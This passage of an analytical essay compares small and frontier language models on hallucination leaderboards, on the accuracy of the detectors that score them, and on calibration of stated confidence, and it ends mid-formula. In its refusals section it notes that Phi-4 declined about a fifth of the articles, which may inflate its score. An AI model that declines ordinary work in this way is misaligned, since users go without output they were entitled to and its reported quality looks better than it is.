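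Training can matter more than size or release date. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* made this case early on with its own Neural Chat 7B, which has a hallucination rate of 2.6% on the August 2025 list, compared with 9.5% for the third version of Mistral 7B. Zhipu AI's GLM-4 9B, released in June 2024, has an even lower rate of 1.3%. It was the first small model on the list to match GPT-4, about 15 months after GPT-4's release. No small model on the list has reached Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.7%.

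The scores converged partly because the test was easy. Vectara replaced the documents in late 2025 because scores were bunching at the top.

### How much depends on the detector

The size of the 2023 gap also depends on the version of HHEM, the detector used to score the summaries. In Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), dated 1 November, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0% and Llama 2 7B had 5.6%, a gap of 2.6 points. In the 2025 edition, the rates are 1.8% and 11.3%, a gap of 9.5 points. Each model has the same answer rate in both editions and the same average summary length to a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the same summaries with a newer detector.

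The first detector could process only 512 tokens at once. A quarter of the documents run to more than 424 words, which would nearly fill that space before the summary began, so the detector probably missed part of the evidence. The larger 2023 gap is therefore more believable. Still, comparing a 2023 score from the first detector with a 2025 score from the second would show hardly any narrowing.

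The newer detector is also far from perfect. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested its open version on four collections of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector clears and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Random guessing gets 50%. HHEM averaged 66% when it judged whole summaries, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a suitable prompt, averaged 77%.

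These figures allow a rough estimate of what the leaderboard misses. If t is the true hallucination rate, s the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and c the share of faithful ones that it clears, then

measured rate = s·t + (1 - c)·(1 - t)

Gemini 2.0 Flash's measured rate of 0.7% includes any false alarms, so the detector must wrongly flag no more than about 1% of that model's faithful summaries. If the detector's balanced accuracy on the leaderboard's documents were also 66%, it would catch only about a third of unfaithful summaries, and a measured gap of 1.5 points between models would correspond to a true gap of four or five. The size of this correction is very uncertain, because the labelled collections differ from Vectara's documents and Vectara says that it scores the leaderboard with a commercial version of HHEM. It is less uncertain that the true gap is larger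 than the measured one, because a detector that misses errors makes models look more alike.

### Longer documents and an apparent reversal

Vectara's replacement test has about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are technically complex texts, such as a manual on which pins control how a device starts up. A new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, limits the summary to a fifth of the original length, and gives the model a set sentence to use when it cannot summarise an article. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to them. Scores from this test aren't comparable with scores from the one it replaced.

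Several of the most capable models did badly. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led the initial ranking with 3.3%. A copy of the leaderboard from March 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano at 3.1%, Phi-4 at 3.7% and Gemma 3 12B at 4.4%. Those three results are less well documented because Vectara's launch announcement doesn't include them, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its nano models. If these figures are accurate, Gemma 3 12B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, has a hallucination rate about nine percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

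The short documents also showed signs of a reversal. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 6.8%, about the same as Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2023, at 6.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 4.6%, did only slightly better than Phi-4 at 4.7% and Gemma 3 1B at 5.3%.

#### Longer summaries

Because one unsupported detail is enough to fail a summary, models that write more have more chances to fail. On the short documents, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 116 words per summary and had 4.5% of its summaries flagged, while Gemma 3 12B averaged 70 words and had 2.8% flagged. Per 10,000 words of summary, the two are nearly even, with 3.9 flagged summaries for Claude and 4.0 for Gemma. Gemma 3 1B averaged only 58 words but had 9.2 flagged summaries per 10,000 words. The correction is crude, since a flagged summary may contain several errors, but length seems to explain most of Gemma 3 12B's lead over Claude.

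It does not explain the results for o3, whose summaries averaged 78 words, or the first DeepSeek-R1, which had a hallucination rate of 14.3% with summaries averaging 77 words. Tamber and colleagues also point out that a model could avoid hallucinating entirely by repeating the article, and neither they nor Vectara measures the quality of the summaries.

#### Refusals

Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only from articles that the model summarised, so declining hard articles can improve a model's score. This is a concern for Phi-4, which declined 19.3% of the articles in the March 2026 copy. It had answered every time on the short documents.

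Refusals alone are unlikely to explain all of Phi-4's lead, however. Its flagged summaries cover about 3% of all the articles. For its rate to reach 10% with no refusals, it would have had to hallucinate on more than a third of the articles it declined, almost ten times its rate on the others. That's possible if the declined articles were the longest and most technical ones. The refusals are also a problem in themselves, because users get no summary for one document in five.

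#### Reasoning models

Another common explanation is that reasoning models include inferences from their reasoning in the summary. The short-document results allow a partial test of this, because Vectara ran some models at several settings.

| Model | Less reasoning (%) | More reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal, high) | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini (low, high) | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off, on) | 4.4 | 4.5 |

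More reasoning lowered the hallucination rate for GPT-5 and o4-mini and made no difference for Claude. DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates far more than DeepSeek-V3 (14.3% against 3.9%), but the revised versions of both models have rates of about 8%. So reasoning does not by itself make a model unfaithful, at least on short texts. It may do so on long and technical texts, where there is more to infer, but Vectara has not published the same comparison for those.

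How GPT-5 compares with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite depends on the documents. On the short ones, the detector flagged 1.4% of summaries by GPT-5 with high reasoning, about half Flash-Lite's 2.9%. On the new documents, which are long and difficult, GPT-5's rate is more than three times Flash-Lite's. Either GPT-5 summarizes such documents badly, or the detector assesses those summaries badly. Reading a sample of the flagged summaries would settle which.

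### What human readers found

FaithBench, a 2025 dataset, contains human annotations of errors in ten models' summaries of 75 articles. The articles are those from Vectara's original set on which automatic detectors disagreed most. Annotators labeled a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or lacked support, "benign" if it was missing from the article but true, and "questionable" if it could go either way.

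Annotators gave each of the 750 summaries one label, marking 396 as unwanted, 84 as benign, 67 as questionable and 203 as consistent. The high error rate partly reflects the choice of articles. The benign category matters for comparing small models with large ones, because a model with more knowledge can add more true facts that are not in the document. A strict faithfulness test counts those additions as errors, although many readers would not mind them.

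HHEM's balanced accuracy on these summaries was 52.6%, barely better than guessing. That figure understates the detector's general accuracy, because the articles were selected based on disagreements among detectors, including HHEM. But it also ranked the ten models poorly. Tamber and colleagues found that Vectara's leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from the human labels. A random order would get about 22 wrong.

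Their alternative, FaithJudge, has a language model judge a summary after showing it other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%, and the number of reversed pairs fell to six. But FaithJudge only works on articles that people have already annotated. For their leaderboard, Tamber and colleagues added questions, summaries and business descriptions from RAGTruth, an older annotated dataset, and left out sources on which no earlier model had made an error.

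The next table compares eight models' FaithJudge rates with their rates on Vectara's short documents. The exact model version sometimes differs between the two.

| Model | Vectara, short documents (%) | Average summary (words) | FaithJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 71 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7 | 139 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0 | 72 | 11.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8 | 80 | 12.5 |
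| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 78 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 98 | 16.1 |
| Single-GPU: Mistral Small 24B | 3.1 | 75 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3 | 80 | 20.7 |

DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model that writes very long summaries, has the worst Vectara score of the eight models but the second-best FaithJudge score. This conflicts with the idea that reasoning models are generally unfaithful. Mistral Small beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Vectara's test but trails it by one point on FaithJudge. That is a difference of only about five responses, so the two models are best treated as equal. Mistral Small trails Gemini 2.5 Flash by almost 11 points.

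FaithJudge misses errors more often than people do, particularly in summaries by Mistral, Qwen and Command-R models, so it may overrate some open-weight models. Using o3-mini as the judge could also favour OpenAI's models, though Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first both with o3-mini as the judge and with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in its place. The published selection includes no model with 15 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't directly measure the gap for small models.

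Other tests also put frontier models ahead. The *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*, from the AI company kluster.ai, reports that when given documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated 1.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.2% and Gemma 3 27B 3.7%. But Gemma 3 27B had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4 on Vectara's short documents. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranks GPT-5 with thinking first among 37 models for controlling hallucinations, although its ranking combines faithfulness with factual accuracy.

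The reversal therefore looks more like a feature of Vectara's test than a general advantage of small models. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is stronger, because the same detector scored every model in the 2023–2025 series and the improvement appears within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It is still unclear how much the gap has narrowed on long documents.

### Small models as checkers

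Tamber and colleagues' comparison of detectors also tests small models on a closely related skill, deciding whether a document supports a summary. One of its several prompts comes from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark of answers based on long documents. FACTS Grounding combines the verdicts of three judge models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), so that no model's bias toward its own writing decides the score.

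Small general-purpose models are much worse than a frontier model of the same period at spotting unsupported statements, even though they make few detectable ones in short summaries. With the FACTS Grounding prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59% balanced accuracy and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 61%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. When Tamber and colleagues had a larger model split the summaries into separate claims first, Llama's average rose to 68% and GPT-4o's fell to 73%, narrowing the gap between them to five points.

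Specialised training narrows the gap further. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to check claims against documents, reached 73.5% on whole summaries. A laptop can hold one small model to write answers and another to check them, but using the first model to check its own answers would probably catch far fewer errors.

### What search does to the recall gap

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model use facts it never stored. A program searches the web or a set of files, puts the results into the prompt, and asks the model to answer from them. Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* argues that summarising tests this same reading step, so a model that rarely hallucinates in summaries should also rarely hallucinate in search-based systems when the search results are accurate.

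Search thus turns a problem of recall, where small models are far behind, into one of faithfulness, where they are close. Suppose search finds the right passage with probability r, the model reports it correctly with probability f, and the model falls back on memory when search fails, with accuracy m. Then

accuracy with search = r·f + (1 - r)·m

On AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.5 9B answers about 15% of questions correctly from memory and Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67%, a gap of 52 points. If search found the right passage for 80% of questions, and Qwen reported it correctly 95% of the time and Claude 97%, they would score about 79% and 91%. The gap would shrink to 12 points, nearly all of it from questions where search failed and the models had to answer from memory.

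These values are assumed, and the calculation probably favors the frontier model, because facts that are hard to find online are often hard for models to recall too. A proper measurement would give small and frontier models the same short factual questions, such as SimpleQA's, with and without the same search engine. Neither Vectara's leaderboard nor FaithJudge does this, since both supply the documents. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improve accuracy on Google's broader FACTS benchmark, but cautions that Google built the test and has the top-scoring model.

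### Queries, conflicting sources and long contexts

The calculation used the same chance of finding the right passage for both models. In practice, the model often writes the search query, and for a question with several steps it must also choose what to look up next. If the small model's queries succeeded only 60% of the time, its accuracy in the example would drop to 63% and the gap would widen to 28 points. Choosing queries requires reasoning, which has improved quickly in small models, but it also requires knowing which names and terms to search for.

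Sources can also be wrong or contradict each other. A model that repeats an outdated page gives a false answer but still scores as faithful. To choose between conflicting sources, a model has to judge which is more plausible or more recent, and a small model has less background knowledge for this. Vectara's test doesn't cover choosing between sources, because each summary is based on only one.

Even frontier models have trouble when they must find and cite their own evidence. With web search on, Claude Opus 4.5 still hallucinated at a rate of about 30% on the test by Fan and colleagues. That is several times the typical rate for Anthropic's models on Vectara's short documents, where the model is given the right document.

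When Vectara sorted its newer articles into ten groups by length, hallucination rates were generally higher for longer articles, and consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones. A prompt containing ten web pages from a search is much more like Vectara's newer articles than like a 200-word news story. On a laptop, long prompts also leave less memory for the model's weights, so the user may have to choose between a larger model and a longer document.

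## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

When a model gives an answer with 60% confidence, the user can decide whether the risk of error is acceptable, using the answer when little is at stake and checking it when a mistake would have serious consequences. The user doesn't get that choice when the model abstains. The stated confidence helps only if about 60% of such answers are right, and if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

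### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers put answers with similar confidence into groups, usually ten, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b - conf_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and acc_b and conf_b are that group's accuracy and average confidence.

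Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 · 0.15 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.11.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example it is 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected if confidence were assigned at random.

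The same model gets 67 of the 100 answers right, so it could reduce its ECE to zero by stating 67% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC would then be 0.5, and the stated confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a case like this to argue for reporting both measures. Some studies instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

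None of these measures counts false answers. OpenAI points out that a model could get every question wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time.

### Where the number comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so one measure of its confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, such as the letter B on a multiple-choice exam. Open-weight models expose these probabilities, but many commercial services do not. Stated confidence can be collected without them by asking the model for a percentage along with its answer. A slower method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears.

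Token probabilities and stated confidence can disagree. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that Claude 2's stated confidence was consistently better calibrated than its token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, found a smaller difference for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is flawed because the models reasoned in writing first, and once a model has written that the answer is C, the probability of the letter C is bound to be high.

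### Eleven small models on a laptop

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements for small models. Shen ran eleven models on a MacBook Air and asked each for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

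In that form of TruthfulQA, the right answer was always the first option, so a model that always picked A would have had a perfect score. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which cut the score for always picking A to 24.8%.

| Model | ARC: right (%) | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: right (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7 | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
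| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5 | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9 | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0 | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9 | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2 | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8 | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5 | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4 | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8 | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5 | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6 | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8 | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7 | 0.401 | 0.519 |
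| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5 | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7 | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6 | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2 | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2 | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1 | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Larger models have a much lower expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On ARC, it falls from 0.497 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.023 for the largest. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, so the gap narrowed because larger models were more accurate, not because they were more cautious.

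From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy on ARC rose by 58 points, while average confidence rose by roughly 6 to 11 points. This is an estimate. If the smallest model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 83%. The largest model's average was between 89 and 94%.

Discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved much less. AUROC rises with size in the Qwen family but is nearly flat for Llama on ARC. Gemma 3 12B gets 89.2% of ARC questions right, but its AUROC there is 0.509, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence is almost no help in spotting its errors.

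### How capability alone lowers the calibration error

A model that states 90% confidence on every question has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50 on a test where it gets 40% right. If more science training raises its score to 90%, its ECE drops to zero, even though it still states 90% confidence on every question. The error returns on a harder test. Qwen2.5 14B's ECE rises from 0.023 on ARC to 0.129 on TruthfulQA, and Gemma 3 12B's rises from 0.068 to 0.262.

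Frontier models show a milder version of this pattern. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, and all but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on easier science trivia and reading questions.

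Psychologists have documented the same hard-easy effect in people, whose confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy as questions get harder. A small model's lower ECE on a familiar exam may therefore reflect only its higher score on that exam. Evidence that stated confidence has become more reliable has to come from tests on which accuracy stays about the same, or from AUROC.

### What recalibration can repair

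A user who knows that a model overstates its confidence can correct the numbers afterwards. Platt scaling does this with a curve fitted to questions whose answers are known:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)), where z = a · ln[c / (1 - c)] + b

Here c is the stated confidence, a stretches or compresses the differences in confidence between answers, and b shifts all the confidences up or down. With a = 1 and b = -3.3, a stated 90% becomes about 25%, which would be about right for Gemma 3 1B on ARC.

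The shift in Platt scaling matters most for the weakest models. The simpler temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. A model that is always more than 50% confident but right only 22.4% of the time will therefore still have an ECE of at least 0.276. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 0.5B had an ECE of 0.283 with temperature scaling and 0.060 with Platt scaling.

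Shen fitted the curves on 200 questions for each combination of model and test. Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations, to about 0.02 in the best cases. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, which was already well calibrated and got slightly worse.

When a is positive, as it was every time, Platt scaling cannot change the order of the answers. An answer with a higher stated confidence also has a higher corrected one, so the AUROC stays the same. After correction, Gemma 3 12B's confidence scores on ARC are close to its accuracy on average, but they still don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

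#### When a small model can answer alone

The practical use of confidence is to let a model answer when its confidence is above a threshold and pass other questions to a person. Shen looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among the model's own answers below 20%, with 95% certainty. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold.

| Combination | Questions the model may answer (%) | Errors among those answers (%) |
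|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B on ARC | 99.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B on ARC | 93.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6 | 14.2 |

In the TruthfulQA case, the corrected confidence had to reach 70.2%. One answer's confidence fell from a stated 100% to 94% after correction, so it passed. Confidence in another answer, about domestic-violence law, fell from 90% to 69.6%, so the question went to a person, and the model's answer was wrong.

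No combination qualified at a 10% error limit, partly because the guarantee is strict and 200 questions are few. A model that gets 16 of 200 questions wrong has an observed error rate of 8%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. Gemma 3 12B did not qualify even at the 20% limit, although it gets only 10.8% of ARC questions wrong. Failing to qualify therefore means that there was too little evidence that the model met the limit, and only in some cases that the model was too unreliable.

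Thresholds also don't carry over between tasks. When Shen reused ARC thresholds on TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, and Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it by about 30 points. This kind of guarantee requires a few hundred questions with known answers for each model and each task.

### Frontier models on difficult questions

Shen's study includes no frontier model. Early evidence on frontier models comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA. OpenAI's larger models were better calibrated than its mini models, whether confidence was measured by the percentage they stated or by how often they repeated an answer over 100 attempts. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being right. All the models overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage.

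*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) used the same approach with open-weight models and found that calibration improved with each increase in size among the Qwen2.5 models tested, from 3B to 7B, 32B and 72B. The objection about accuracy applies to both results. GPT-4o was right on 38% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, compared with 9% for GPT-4o mini, so if both had stated the same high confidence, the mini model would have looked much worse calibrated.

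*Humanity's Last Exam* provides a longer series of calibration results for frontier models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions, keeping only those that several frontier models had failed. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer and reported the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count more than they do in ECE. *HLE-Verified* (2026) later tested newer models on the original questions and on a corrected set.

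| Model | Right (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 | 82 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, corrected set | 48.2 | 49 | 97 |

Calibration error fell from 89% for GPT-4o to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro got more questions right, as also happened with Qwen2.5 on grade-school science. The last column, which approximates a model's average confidence if it is overconfident throughout, rose slightly, from 92 to 96. DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the table that seems to have had noticeably lower confidence.

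Comparing the same model's results before and after corrections to the exam shows the effect more directly. On the questions that *HLE-Verified* revised, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

These errors are much larger than most of Shen's, but we can't conclude from this that frontier models are worse calibrated than small ones. The exam's questions were chosen because frontier models fail them, and Phan and colleagues' main results include no open-weight models with 15 billion parameters or fewer.

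#### Larger and smaller commercial models

The best frontier models do well on a test with a wider range of difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 private multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from famous books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

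A Brier score depends partly on accuracy. A model that is right with probability A and always states that confidence scores A · (1 - A). At Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 82.7%, that would be 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, and lower is better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right but scored 0.105, far better than the 0.208 expected from constant confidence at that accuracy. People, or at least this one, can still be better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at telling which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

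Within each generation, the more expensive model scored better. But newer models did not always improve on older ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, 0.367, behind the company's previous generation.

Larger models also aren't always better calibrated. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) measured models' stated confidence in individual claims from biographies. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.09 and GPT-4o mini 0.17, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly worse than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.23 against 0.21. Since Google and OpenAI don't disclose these models' sizes, neither study provides much evidence about models that fit on a laptop.

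### Small and frontier models with the same prompt

Two studies each gave small open-weight models and frontier models the same test. The first, by Michael and colleagues, includes a task called LifeEval that largely removes differences in accuracy between models. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. Even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8% accuracy, and nearly all the models come close to that.

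The last column below shows how strongly overconfidence rises with difficulty. A value near 1 means that confidence barely changes between easy and hard questions, and 0 means that it falls as much as accuracy does.

| Model | Average score (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 59.9 | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5 | 72.0 | 0.185 | 0.87 |
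| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| o3 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) is more than five times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the difference in accuracy is too small to explain the gap. The 8B model has a lower ECE than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only because its stated confidence is lower on average. That confidence hardly changes whether the target is one year or twenty, while the confidence of the best frontier models follows the real odds closely.

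This is the clearest evidence of a gap in stated confidence, though it covers only one small model from July 2024 and one unusual task. Most of the frontier models in the comparison are also newer and reason before answering, so size is only one of several differences.

The second study suggests the opposite. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) asked five models to answer questions in their own words and then judge whether the answer was good. They calculated confidence from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" in that judgment. The table shows results for a single answer per question on TruthfulQA, the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions.

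| Model | TruthfulQA: right (%) | AUROC | MMLU: right (%) | AUROC | MedMCQA: right (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 0.71 | 56 | 0.62 | 42 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60 | 0.51 | 60 | 0.51 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61 | 0.73 | 48 | 0.66 | 31 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48 | 0.71 | 38 | 0.67 | 19 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 36 | 0.57 | 35 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.65 |

Smaller models are less accurate, but they are no worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. On MMLU and MedMCQA, all three small models have a higher AUROC, which measures this ability, than GPT-4.1, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. The near-random results for gpt-oss-120B come from the method used here to measure confidence, since the average probability of the tokens in its answers gave an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74.

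Kapikiran and colleagues describe this as stable calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and they report no expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was also well behind the frontier by the time they published. Each model's AUROC depends on its own mistakes, and a weak model makes more wild errors, which may be easier to flag than a strong model's plausible ones. If a model is right 19% of the time, a user who keeps only its more confident answers will probably still get mostly wrong ones.

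The two studies are compatible if small models' token probabilities contain information that their stated percentages leave out. In Shen's study, stated confidence gave AUROCs mostly between 0.47 and 0.66, lower than most of the small-model values here, although the models and questions differ. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tests models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and also gets an AUROC of 0.69 from likelihoods, by combining two scores that reach only 0.60 and 0.63 separately. Anyone running an open-weight model can read these probabilities, so some of the gap may come from asking the model for a percentage instead.

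### Reasoning and post-training

Reasoning before answering seems to help calibration. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models also gave more precise numbers. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o always rounded to a multiple of 5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 18% of the time.

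Those groups differ in more than reasoning, so comparing one model at several settings is a better test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining and more likely to give confident false answers.

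This matters for small models because Shen's prompt asked for only a letter and a number, which left no room to reason first. Qwen3.5 9B can reason at length before it states a confidence, and that confidence may match its accuracy much better than Qwen2.5 7B's did. None of these studies has measured whether it does.

The effect of the rest of post-training is less clear. People who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones, which would teach a model to sound sure. Michael and colleagues suggest this as one cause of overconfidence. Developers could instead reward accurate confidence percentages, much as Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions it usually got wrong.

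### Comparing release dates

Three of Shen's models are similar in size, so they allow a rough comparison of older and newer releases. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B came out in September 2024, and Gemma 3 4B in March 2025. Their ECEs on ARC are almost the same, at 0.229 for Qwen, 0.240 for Llama and 0.224 for Gemma. On TruthfulQA, Gemma's ECE is clearly the worst, at 0.541, compared with 0.389 for Qwen and 0.425 for Llama.

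Gemma's higher stated confidence explains its difference from Llama, since both models get about 41% of TruthfulQA right but Gemma's confidence averages roughly 95%, against 84% for Llama. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models also have similar accuracy, and Gemma, the newer of the two, again has the higher ECE on both tests. A comparison spanning six months and two developers is too limited to establish a decline, but it shows no sign of steady improvement.

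No one appears to have run the same confidence test on successive generations of a small model family and on the frontier models of each date. *Truth in Contrast* includes both Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in similar sizes, but its main results compare methods and languages. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that developers and researchers rarely report calibration and robustness for the same small models on the same questions. Small models trailed frontier models on LifeEval, but it is unknown whether that gap has narrowed since 2023.

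### Calibration over a whole text

One related measurement does cover two generations of a model family, although it concerns generated text instead of answers to questions. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared two averages. Log loss is the average of -log(probability) that a model assigns to each token of a text written by people. Entropy is the same average over text that the model writes itself. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal:

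entropy calibration error = |entropy - log loss|

If entropy is too high, the text drifts into incoherence, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive. Base models start close to the right level, but their entropy climbs as the text gets longer. Cao and colleagues measured this in models of about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. They then fitted the error to a power of model size N:

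error ∝ N^s

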